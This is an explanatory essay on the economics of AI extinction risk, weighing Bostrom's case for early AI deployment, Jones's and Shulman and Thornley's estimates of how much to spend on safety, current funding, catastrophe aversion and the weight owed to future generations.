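The mathematician Olle Häggström, who admires Bostrom's earlier work, attacked the new paper in a blog essay. *Full speed ahead!* objects that the paper never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, though he doesn't ask for unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban.

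This objection is especially strong against a calculation based on the VSL, because Schelling's case for the method rested on the preferences of the people at risk. A worker who takes a dangerous job for extra pay has, at least in principle, accepted the risk. But nobody has asked the world's population what chance of extinction they would accept for a longer life, and their preferences can't be inferred from a formula for life expectancy.

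Haggstrom also doubts the paper's assumption that people would trade years of life one for one. He guesses that the average person, if asked whether they would accept a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to age 1,000, would find the question crazy. He has no survey to support this, and people might think differently if a treatment that extended life existed. But his guess is at least as plausible as the paper's assumption, because many people care about how their children and their society will fare, which a count of their own years leaves out.

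Bostrom expects people's concerns for their relatives to roughly cancel, since an old person may favor delaying AI for the sake of a grandchild, while a young person may favor developing it quickly for the sake of a grandparent. That argument works for affection among people now alive, but it doesn't cover people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died. Häggström says he is one of them.

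His third complaint is that the paper leaves out future generations, whose existence extinction would prevent. Bostrom has told readers who raised the same point that he wouldn't defend the narrow view as correct all things considered. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out the implications of one part at a time. He added that governments already act more as if they served their living citizens than as if they served everyone who might ever exist.

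That is a fair defense of the exercise, but a threshold that counts only living people's years of life can't settle a decision for anyone who also cares about other things. Häggström claims that Bostrom sometimes recommends launching at a 95 percent risk. In the basic timing model without discounting, this happens only if safety work lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 percent a year, which means that waiting is almost useless.

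Another problem is that Bostrom, in a footnote, allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose AI were certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. The average would be 56 years, which is more than the 40 expected without AI, so the project would pass. Few people would accept the comparison with surgery here, because the average treats years as interchangeable between people, and a person who dies gets nothing from someone else's extra centuries. The case Bostrom mainly discusses is less troubling because everyone faces the same odds, so the average is also each person's own prospect.

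### Whether extra centuries count in proportion

Bostrom's 97 percent assumes that 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40 years. No evidence exists on people with centuries ahead of them, but the value of a statistical life (VSL) at ordinary ages can be used to partly test this assumption. If the value of a life were proportional to the years left, a 20-year-old with 60 years left would have a VSL one and a half times that of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, and a 70-year-old with 15 years left would have a VSL less than two-fifths of the 40-year-old's.

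Actual estimates don't follow this pattern. In wage data, Joseph Aldy and Kip Viscusi found that the VSL rises through early adulthood, peaks in middle age and then falls. The fall fits the idea that remaining years matter, but the rise doesn't. However, young workers also earn less and can't easily borrow against future income, which would lower their VSL however much they valued their remaining years.

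Surveys can reach people past working age. Alan Krupnick and colleagues asked residents of Hamilton, Ontario, aged 40 to 75 what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. The amounts stayed about the same up to age 70 and were about 30 percent lower after that. Taken literally, these answers imply that a person with 15 years left to live values their life at about 70 percent as much as someone with 40 years left.

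Two explanations fit this equally well and have very different implications for AI:

- *Each extra year adds less than the last.* If the value of a life rises with its length to the power 0.36, then 15 years are worth 70 percent as much as 40. At that rate 1,400 years are worth only 3.6 times as much as 40, and the break-even risk falls from 97 to 72 percent.
- *People discount later years.* A discount rate of about 7 percent a year gives the same 70 percent. The break-even risk then falls to about 25 percent on Bostrom's assumption of a constant yearly death rate. If people could instead count on living their full 40 years, it would be about 6 percent, because most of the discounted value of a long life comes in its first few decades.

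If an AI added only 20 years, the 33 percent would fall to 14 percent under the first explanation and about 9 percent under the second, with a constant death rate.

The survey may understate how much the remaining years matter. The amounts people say they would pay barely change with the size of a risk reduction, and they may respond just as little to the number of years it protects. Older people may also offer more because they have more savings and less time to spend them. Some evidence does support valuing a life in proportion to the years remaining. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission briefly adopted a doubled VSL for children, which is about what proportionality predicts for a child with 80 years ahead. However, that figure came partly from parents, who weren't valuing their own lives.

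Bostrom considers a more extreme version of the doubt, the "full cup" view that a life is complete at about 70 and later years add little. He replies that old age now often brings illness and loneliness, and that centuries of good health would be different. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that life doesn't lose its value at 70. But those patients were choosing between better health and a few more weeks of life, so their answers are little evidence of what a healthy person of 40 would risk for the years from 200 to 1,400.

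## How much to spend on reducing the risk

In his paper on safety spending, Jones takes AI's arrival as given and asks only how much to pay to make it safer. A dollar spent on safety is a dollar less to consume now, but it slightly raises everyone's chance of living out the rest of their life. Society should keep spending until the last dollar brings in no more than it costs. He turns that condition into a formula:

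s / (1 − s) = responsiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Here s is the share of income spent on safety. Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption and is about 180 at a VSL of $10 million. Jones multiplies responsiveness, risk and the value of remaining life, using numbers he considers low, and gets 0.01 × 1 percent × 180 = 1.8 percent.

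A responsiveness of 0.01 means that doubling the safety budget would lower a 1 percent risk to 0.993 percent. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so this cut of 0.007 percentage points is worth about $235 billion to them. Doubling the budget would therefore be well worth the money if the budget were $1 billion, but not if it were $1 trillion.

### The fuller model

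Responsiveness probably changes as spending grows, so Jones replaces it with assumptions about how much risk money can remove.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no safety spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money can ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
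| VSL | $10 million | $5–15 million |

In the baseline, spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Further spending would reduce the risk by less and less, and no amount would bring it below 0.5 percent. The baseline also sets gamma to 2. A typical 40-year-old will have only 30 years left when the risk arrives. That, together with discounting at 1 percent a year, lowers the value of remaining life from 180 years of consumption to about 120.

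The next table gives the best level of spending in the March 2025 version of the paper. Each row after the first changes one input.

| Case | Share of GDP to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
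| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| 20 years until the risk arrives | 10.2% | 0.62% |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, because less money then does the job.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent.

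Society should spend nothing on reducing the risk if even the first dollar buys too little safety. As a rough test, Jones multiplies the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best budget is zero. In the baseline, people would pay 0.5 percent × 120 = 0.6 years' GDP, and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, people would pay only 0.06 years' GDP and the product would be 0.3, so society should spend nothing.

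### Counting every year of spending

The baseline result fails a simple comparison of cost and benefit. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years' GDP. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth 0.33 percent × 120 years' GDP = 0.4 years' GDP, or about a quarter of the cost.

The model makes a units error by valuing remaining life in years of consumption but counting the cost of ten years of spending as if it lasted one year. The test for zero spending includes a factor of 10 because ten years of spending remove more risk than one. But they also cost ten times as much, so the factor should cancel. The baseline product is then 0.3, well below 1. Without the test's rough approximations, the first dollar spent on safety returns about 42 cents, and the best budget for a 1 percent risk is zero.

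Counting all ten years makes each published share the right answer for a risk ten times as high.

| Risk with no safety spending | Best share of GDP, as published | Best share, counting all ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | not given | 8.3% |
| 10% | not given | 15.8% |

Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. Only about 15 percent of the simulation runs justify any spending, though about half do if the risk could be as high as 10 percent. With the same correction, the 1.8 percent from the short formula becomes 1.8 percent of a single year's GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 0.18 percent of GDP a year, or about $56 billion annually.

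*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the published chapter, still concludes that most scenarios justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that even a 1 percent probability of disaster would justify "economically large" action. Under his baseline assumptions about how effectively spending reduces the risk, that is true at the 5 or 10 percent that the surveyed AI researchers gave as their median estimates, but not at 1 percent.

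### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also offers a comparison with Covid-19 that doesn't depend on the model. The disease killed about 0.3 percent of Americans, and people cut back their economic activity enough to reduce GDP by nearly 4 percent. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might make sense.

The Covid loss of 4 percent of GDP came from a short emergency. If it was a fair price for avoiding a 0.3 percent risk, then avoiding a 1 percent risk would justify spending about 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for ten years. This is close to his minimum of 1 percent, but it assumes the spending removes the whole risk. The Covid loss was also far below what the VSL would justify. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 0.3 percent risk is worth $30,000 a person, and 4 percent of GDP was about $3,400 a person.

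Jones says there is "little sense" that 4 percent was the best amount, and doesn't want to dwell on the analogy. In an earlier paper, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that Americans would have given up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming it would kill 0.44 percent of them. So the episode shows that a rich country will accept a large loss to avoid deaths, but not how much avoiding them is worth to it.

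Two differences weaken the comparison further. Lashkari points out that Covid's deaths and the cost of preventing them were plain to see, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what to buy. Chevalier adds that people who stayed home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and that a government could give its own citizens vaccines first. Research that prevents extinction protects every country, including those that paid nothing, so each has a reason to leave the bill to others. (Her own comparison, with asteroid defense, implies much less spending than the VSL does.)

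Lashkari suggests climate change as another parallel. The United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting it, so Jones's minimum has a precedent, though the data on climate change are much better than the data on AI risk.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* looks at specific measures instead of a share of GDP. Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year American program of pandemic defenses, steps to lower the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. They deliberately choose assumptions that count against the program:

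1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The program lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At a VSL of $7 million, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

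The program passes the cost-benefit test, and about 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. The benefits are over 20 times the costs with the department's main VSL of $11.8 million, a 3 percent discount rate and a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely.

The result depends on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk, for which there is little direct evidence. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that differ in whatever we are unsure about, and they claim that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. That seems a modest claim for the whole program. But AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, and they don't say how much of the 0.1 points it contributes. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI portion would be worth its cost if it prevented a catastrophe in one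 of every 65,000 worlds.

One objection is that health systems often refuse to pay this much for a year of life. Shulman and Thornley reply that the common American threshold of $50,000 per healthy year dates from the 1990s and was never well founded. At $100,000 per healthy year, the benefit is $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000, the program as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test on the cautious assumptions, although Shulman and Thornley believe many of its parts would still pass.

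Sharing costs is a partial answer to free-riding. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone. A group of countries could split the bill and each gain more than it paid, but someone would still have to organize the group.

### What the money would buy

The two papers give very different estimates of how effective spending is. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, more than 20 times as much. Part of the gap arises because their program covers more dangers and their estimate includes catastrophes that leave survivors. They also start with the most promising measures, while Jones spreads the effect of the money over a whole economy's output.

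Early spending probably reduces risk more per dollar than later spending. Shulman and Thornley give the example of an engineered disease that has a 10 percent chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10 percent chance of destroying civilization, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories might halve the chance of escape, and better detection might halve the chance that an escape destroys civilization. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other removes only 0.25 more, because there is less risk left to remove. If AI safety works the same way, the first billions could be an excellent investment even if spending 1 percent of GDP would be wasteful.

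Spending could also increase the risk, which Jones's model rules out. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post, presented Jones's result as proof of neglect ("3 OOMs" means a thousandfold). A commenter on the post asked how much risk each dollar removes, noted that people in the field often accuse one another of making the danger worse, and worried that $100 billion a year could do net harm. This is a serious objection to a sudden, large increase in spending, since research meant for safety can also make AI more capable. It is a weaker objection to a gradual increase that funders can stop.

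*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which an AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent when the starting risk is lower. These returns are very large by Jones's standards, but they depend on assumptions about how fast safety research progresses, which no experiment has measured.

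### Paying for safety or slowing down

In Jones's formula, society buys safety while AI develops at its own pace. Lashkari doubts that the two can be separated so neatly, since most of the proposals in a leading 2024 paper on managing AI risk would also affect how AI develops. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended the conference where Jones presented his paper, says the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. Jones himself includes slowing AI down among the possible ways to spend the money.

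If safety requires delaying AI, the main cost is lost growth, which doesn't appear in any safety budget. The model of a one-time decision to adopt AI can estimate how much a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. With gamma at 2, waiting one year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.2 percentage points. With gamma at 1, the threshold is about 0.7 points, because people value the lost growth more. If AI would also halve mortality, the threshold with gamma at 2 rises to about 0.65 points, because some people would die during the wait.

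In Gan's model, safety research can be increased to some extent without delaying new capabilities, because the computing power for it can be taken from customers. Taking computing power from capability research does delay them, which also gives safety researchers more time. A rule that took it only from customers came within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also slowed capability research. This result would weaken Lashkari's objection if safety research is as effective as the model assumes.

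### Whether the money would save more lives elsewhere

Another comment on the forum post pointed out that charities that GiveWell recommends save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, 1/2,000 of a $10 million VSL. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing governments, which already use the VSL for their own citizens, and wasn't ranking causes for donors.

The $5,000 cost of saving a life should be compared with what safety spending costs per life saved, counting everyone in the world, and not with the $10 million, which is the most Americans would pay to save a life. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which saves an average of 20 million of the world's 8 billion people at about $1.5 million each. Shulman and Thornley's program costs at most $80,000 per life saved if it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points,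 or $16,000 if it lowers it by 0.5.

So a donor who values everyone equally and accepts any of these estimates should give to the charities first. But the charities could not keep saving lives for $5,000 each if they received hundreds of billions of dollars, and the most promising AI research might reduce risk by much more per dollar than either plan does on average. To match the charities, $1 billion spent on such research would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points.

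### What people spend now

The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main philanthropic funders. Many of its figures are best guesses, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
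| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

With the smaller funders, the totals are about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Funding may grow further. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of Coefficient Giving expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Funding for independent checks on AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value those companies.

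Companies' own spending is harder to determine. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed publishing how it divides its computing power. Safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's total spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year. If research used all of it, safety's share would be $2.4 billion, but the true figure must be lower because customers use much of the computing power. Salaries would add to that figure.

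Other contributions are smaller. Nvidia has promised British safety researchers computing power worth about $50 million a year for five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Chevalier notes that the US government cut spending on AI risk in its 2026 budgets.

If five leading companies each spent $2.4 billion a year, the total with philanthropy would be about $14 billion a year. Jones's minimum of 1 percent of American GDP is about $310 billion, more than 20 times as much. At a VSL of $10 million, without discounting and counting only American lives, spending $14 billion a year for ten years would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.004 percentage points, or 1 in 24,000. Ten years at $310 billion would have to lower the risk by 0.09 points. That would mean cutting a 1 percent risk by about a tenth, or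 a 10 percent risk by less than a hundredth. Jones has also called $100 billion a year "straightforward" to justify. Ten years at that level would have to lower the risk by 0.03 points. On his assumptions about effectiveness, it would lower a 1 percent risk by only 0.011 points, which is too little, but a 5 percent risk by 0.055 points, which is enough.

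## What changes when everyone may die at once

The simplest way to value human extinction is to add up the deaths. At a VSL of $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion to them, slightly more than annual US GDP. This method treats extinction as many separate deaths on the same day. It leaves out the people who would have been born later and assumes that someone could pay such an amount.

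### Adding up people and countries

World income is about $115 trillion a year. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, each person's VSL is about 118 times their annual income, and all the lives in the world are worth 118 × $115 trillion, or about $13.6 quadrillion. The alternative is to value every life at the American VSL.

| Who counts, and at what value | Value of all lives | Value of one percentage point of risk | Americans' share of the total |
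|---|---|---|---|
| Americans only, $10 million each | $3.4 quadrillion | $34 trillion | 100% |
| Everyone, VSL in proportion to income | $13.6 quadrillion | $136 trillion | 25% |
| Everyone, $10 million each | $80 quadrillion | $800 trillion | 4% |

Some data support scaling the VSL by income. Chevalier notes that European incomes and European estimates of the VSL are both about half the American figures. But the method gives poor people very little weight. At about $320,000 each, the lives of India's 1.45 billion people come to $460 trillion. That is less than a seventh of the American total, though India has more than four times as many people.

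The case for equal values is that a low VSL reflects scarce money rather than a smaller loss. With a gamma of 1, a dollar is worth about 31 times as much to the average Indian as to the average American. An Indian VSL of $320,000 therefore represents about as much utility as an American VSL of $10 million, so the two deaths are equally bad by that measure. American agencies already reason this way at home, where they don't use a lower VSL for a rule that mainly protects poor people.

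The argument against valuing every life at $10 million is that somebody has to pay for the safety. At that value, cutting the risk that everyone dies by one percentage point is worth seven years of the world's income. If the Indian government bought safety at that price, it would have to take the money from clinics and clean water, which save far more lives per rupee. Local values of a statistical life therefore make sense when a country decides how to spend its own money, but much less sense when an American company or government decides how much risk to impose on Indians.

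### Ten percent of people, or a 10 percent chance of losing everyone

A 10 percent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a randomly chosen 10 percent of people both mean 800 million expected deaths, and both give each person a 10 percent chance of dying. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies expected deaths by the VSL, so it puts the same price on both. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call a preference for the certain loss "catastrophe aversion" and the opposite preference "catastrophe acceptance".

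Two examples show why people might prefer either to split up a risk or to share it. The US president and vice president don't fly together, because the country needs one of them to survive. Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of which is defective. He thought they should all take the same plane, because splitting up improves nobody's chances and guarantees that three of them will lose the fourth. Extinction has features of both cases, since it leaves no one to mourn or carry on.

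If only the interests of living people count, the certain death of 10 percent of humanity may well be worse than a 10 percent chance of extinction. Suppose those deaths also cut the survivors' consumption by a fifth. On the utility scale with a gamma of 2 and a v of 6, each survivor would lose 0.25 units a year. The average loss per person would be 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.825 units, against 0.6 for the 10 percent chance of extinction.

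In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) found that avoiding catastrophes conflicts with sharing risk fairly. Take two people and one expected death. If one person bears all the risk, exactly one person dies. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of dying, there is a 25 percent chance that nobody dies and a 25 percent chance that both do. Anyone who prefers the fairer arrangement therefore accepts a wider spread of outcomes, including the chance that both die. This result is important for regulating factories but has little bearing on extinction, because it assumes that deaths are independent, and because everyone in the comparison above already faces an equal risk.

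Surveys mostly find catastrophe acceptance. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to groups. Thirteen showed acceptance, three showed aversion and three were mixed. In one study of 222 people, two-thirds thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents on the London Underground were worse than the same number in one accident, and a fifth thought the single accident was worse.

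The best-known exception is *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982), in which 100 of 118 respondents said it was better to sacrifice one unidentified person out of 100 than to expose all 100 to independent 1-in-100 risks of death. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose to share the risk.

One way to express these attitudes is to raise the number of deaths to a power. A power of 1 is neutral, a power above 1 shows aversion, and a power below 1 shows acceptance. Rheinberger estimated a power of 0.84 from choices about road accidents. Applied to extinction, that power would make a 10 percent chance that everyone dies count 31 percent less than the certain death of 10 percent of people. A power of 1.2 would make the same chance count 58 percent more.

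The 0.84 deserves little weight here. Most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the rest of society always survived. The answers also depend on the wording. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and respondents choose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected deaths. 72 percent took the certain outcome when the options described lives saved, but 78 percent took the gamble when the same options described deaths. People may also fail to feel the difference between large numbers, as some psychologists believe.

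The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wants governments to give large disasters extra weight. He compares a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die with the certain death of 200 people. The expected deaths are equal, but he argues that losing two-thirds of the US population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. His argument is plausible when a disaster would leave survivors without working institutions. It's harder to apply to extinction, which leaves no survivors.

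Giving catastrophes extra weight also has a drawback that Sunstein's example doesn't show. A government that raises the number of deaths to the power of 1.2 would rather kill 14 percent of people by lottery than run a 10 percent risk of extinction. Every citizen's chance of dying would then be 14 percent instead of 10, and anyone who cared only about their own survival would object. Rheinberger and Treich point out that rules sensitive to catastrophe can override unanimous preferences in this way.

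Several European countries limit how often an accident may kill more than a given number of people. Under a neutral limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. A stricter limit might require it to be a hundred times as rare. Rheinberger and Treich criticize such limits for having little theoretical basis, and applying one to extinction illustrates the problem. If a neutral limit allowed an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, it would allow the death of 8 billion people once in 80 trillion years, which is thousands of times the age of the universe. Nobody could show that AI, or anything else, meets that standard. The limit also ignores benefits, so it can't help judge a technology that might save many lives.

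Posner put the extra weight into the VSL itself. For an extinction in 2100, he valued 12 billion lives at $28 million each, a high figure he chose to reflect the horror of the event, for a total of $336 quadrillion. This is 560 times the $600 trillion he reached in the same book by discounting lives for a very small probability. He based neither adjustment on measurements of what people would pay to avoid extinction.

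### Caring whether others survive

A parent who would pay $100,000 to remove a 1 percent risk to their own life might pay another $100,000 to protect their child. Extinction would kill both, but adding the second sum may count the child twice, since the child is already among the 340 million people in the total. Whether it does depends on what the parent cares about.

Suppose two neighbors would each pay $100 for their own safety and $50 for the other's. A program that protects both costs each of them $130.

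- *Each cares only about the other's safety.* The program is worth $150 to each neighbor, which is more than the cost. Both want it, and the extra $50 belongs in the sum.
- *Each cares about the other's welfare as a whole.* The other neighbor gains $100 of safety but pays $130, a net loss of $30. Valued at 50 cents on the dollar, that loss adds $15 to the $30 that each neighbor already loses. Both reject the program, and adding the $50 would have given the wrong answer.

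Economists worked out this distinction in the 1980s and 1990s. It means that concern for others justifies a higher total only if people care more about other people's safety than about the rest of their wellbeing. Parents may well feel this way about small children, but it is less obvious that strangers feel it about each other. The estimates probably already include some concern for others, since Rheinberger and Treich cite evidence that it affects answers in VSL studies.

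Extinction also makes a person's own death worse for them, because nobody is left to inherit their savings. A worker who takes a dangerous job knows that their family would inherit, which makes the prospect of death slightly less bad. If this offsets a tenth of the loss, a wage study measures only the other nine-tenths, and dying with no heirs would be about 11 percent worse than the VSL implies.

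A person's wish that humanity continue is different from concern for any living person. No one else's VSL includes it, so an analyst can add it without double counting, unless the analyst also counts the welfare of future people.

### People not yet born

Jones's model of safety spending originally considers only people alive today. He then adds the welfare of future people to the value of the lives at stake. He gives them a small weight, counting only as many future people as there are people today and valuing each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a typical 40-year-old, because they would live their whole lives from birth. He says this triples the value of what extinction would destroy.

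In the March 2025 version of the paper, Jones finds that this raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP a year. In his simulations, the average rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent, and the share of runs in which society should spend nothing falls from 33 to 15 percent.

These figures have the same problem as his others, because the model counts ten years of spending as one year. The 29.5 percent figure also reflects a value about 3.7 times as high, not 3. When all ten years are counted, the best budget for a 1 percent risk is zero if only living people matter, 2.7 percent of GDP if the value at stake triples, and 4.9 percent if it is 3.7 times as high. So even a modest concern for future people can decide whether large-scale spending on a 1 percent risk makes sense.

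Longtermists give future people much more weight because they argue that a person's welfare matters equally whenever they live. Writers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill stress that trillions of people could still be born if humanity survives. If there would be one trillion future people, and each life has the value Jones uses, extinction would be about 250 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. Under his model, it would then be worth Americans giving up about half of GDP every year for a decade to reduce a 1 percent risk of extinction.

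Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. A person who never exists doesn't miss anything, so on these views the loss from extinction is limited to the people it kills, and the right weight on future people is zero. This fits how people think about family size, since few believe that a couple who decide against a third child have harmed anyone. But it also implies that if everyone alive freely chose to have no children and lived happily to old age, there would be nothing to regret in humanity's end. Some philosophers accept this, though many people, including some without children, would find it a terrible waste.

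The disagreement affects the timing of AI even more than the budget for safety. With growth as the only benefit of AI counted and a gamma of 2, waiting one year was worthwhile if it lowered the risk by at least 0.2 percentage points. Most of the loss from waiting falls on people now alive, who miss a year of faster growth. People born in later centuries lose almost nothing from a short delay, but extinction would prevent them from existing. If including them triples the loss from extinction, the threshold falls to about 0.07 points. With a trillion future people, it falls below 0.001 points.

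The VSL can't be used to set the weight on people who don't exist yet, because they have no money to give up for safety. An analyst has to choose that weight on other grounds and should also report the result with a weight of zero, as Jones does.

### No survivors to pay or be paid

The compensation test, which is whether a project's winners could compensate its losers, is useless after a gamble that risks extinction. If the gamble succeeds, the risk has done people no harm that requires compensation. If it fails, nobody is left to pay or be paid, so any compensation has to come before the gamble.

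AI companies would need $34 trillion to compensate every American with $100,000 for bearing a 1 percent risk of death. Paying everyone in the world in proportion to income would take $136 trillion, more than the world earns in a year. The companies could instead promise a share of their later profits, since they would owe the money only if humanity survived to collect it. But the payments would still come out of the wealth that AI created.

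The courts can't do much about this. Ordinarily, a company that may have to pay damages has a reason to be careful. But if a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of extinction, its own expected loss is at most $10 billion, while the expected loss to everyone is $136 trillion. After an extinction, there would be no court to award damages. A judge would have to act beforehand, and Johnson argues that the usual test for an injunction, which balances the harm to each side, starts to break down when one of the harms is the end of the planet.

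Income also limits what people would pay to prevent a catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, put the total value of American lives at about $3,000 trillion and the present value of the next 40 years of US GDP at about $800 trillion. They conclude that adding up VSLs overstates what a society would pay when many people may die.

An alternative is to find the permanent cut in everyone's consumption that would be as bad as the deaths. If a life is valued at seven times lifetime consumption and gamma is 2, an event that kills a share p of the population is as bad as losing a share 7p/(1 + 7p) of consumption. The same formula gives the share of consumption one person would pay to avoid a personal risk p of death.

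| Share of people killed | Adding up VSLs | Equally bad cut in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 35% | 26% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% |
| 100% | 700% | 87.5% |

As with one person's risk, the plain sum works only for small losses, so the $3.4 quadrillion figure is useful only for pricing small changes in risk. The right-hand column shows the most that people could rationally sacrifice, which is still far more than any government spends on preventing catastrophes.

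### More than one catastrophe

AI is one of several threats, and people would pay less to remove them all than the sum of what they would pay to remove each one alone. With a gamma of 2 and a v of 6, a person who faced two separate 10 percent risks of death would give up 37.5 percent of consumption to remove either one, but only 53 percent to remove both, because the second payment would come out of a smaller income.

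Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can make ordinary cost-benefit analysis unreliable. Suppose removing either of the two 10 percent risks costs 30 percent of a person's consumption.

1. If they do nothing, their chance of surviving both is 81 percent, and expected utility is 0.81 × 6 = 4.86.
2. If they remove one, they keep 70 percent of their consumption and survive with a probability of 90 percent. Expected utility is 0.9 × 5.57 = 5.01.
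3. If they remove both, they survive for certain but keep only 49 percent of their consumption. Expected utility is 4.96.

Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, yet it is best to pay for only one. *Death and Destruction*, a set of lecture slides by Martin and Pindyck (2017), describes five catastrophes that are each worth averting, but society should perhaps avert only three.

Their later paper applies the idea to pandemics and severe recessions. If a pandemic about as deadly as the Spanish flu strikes once every 50 years on average, people would give up about 10 percent of consumption permanently to end the danger. They would give up about 23 percent to end the danger of severe recessions. For both together, they would pay less than 31 percent, not 33. But the two threats also increase each other's importance. About 40 percent of what people would pay to avoid pandemics comes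 from the risk of recessions, because a poorer society suffers more from any further loss. (These figures assume a gamma of 3.)

A budget for AI risk calculated in isolation is therefore too high if society must also pay for protection against several other dangers. The correction is small when the measures are cheap. Ten programs that each cost 0.1 percent of GDP barely affect one another, but ten on the scale of Jones's 15.8 percent would leave people with less than a fifth of their income.

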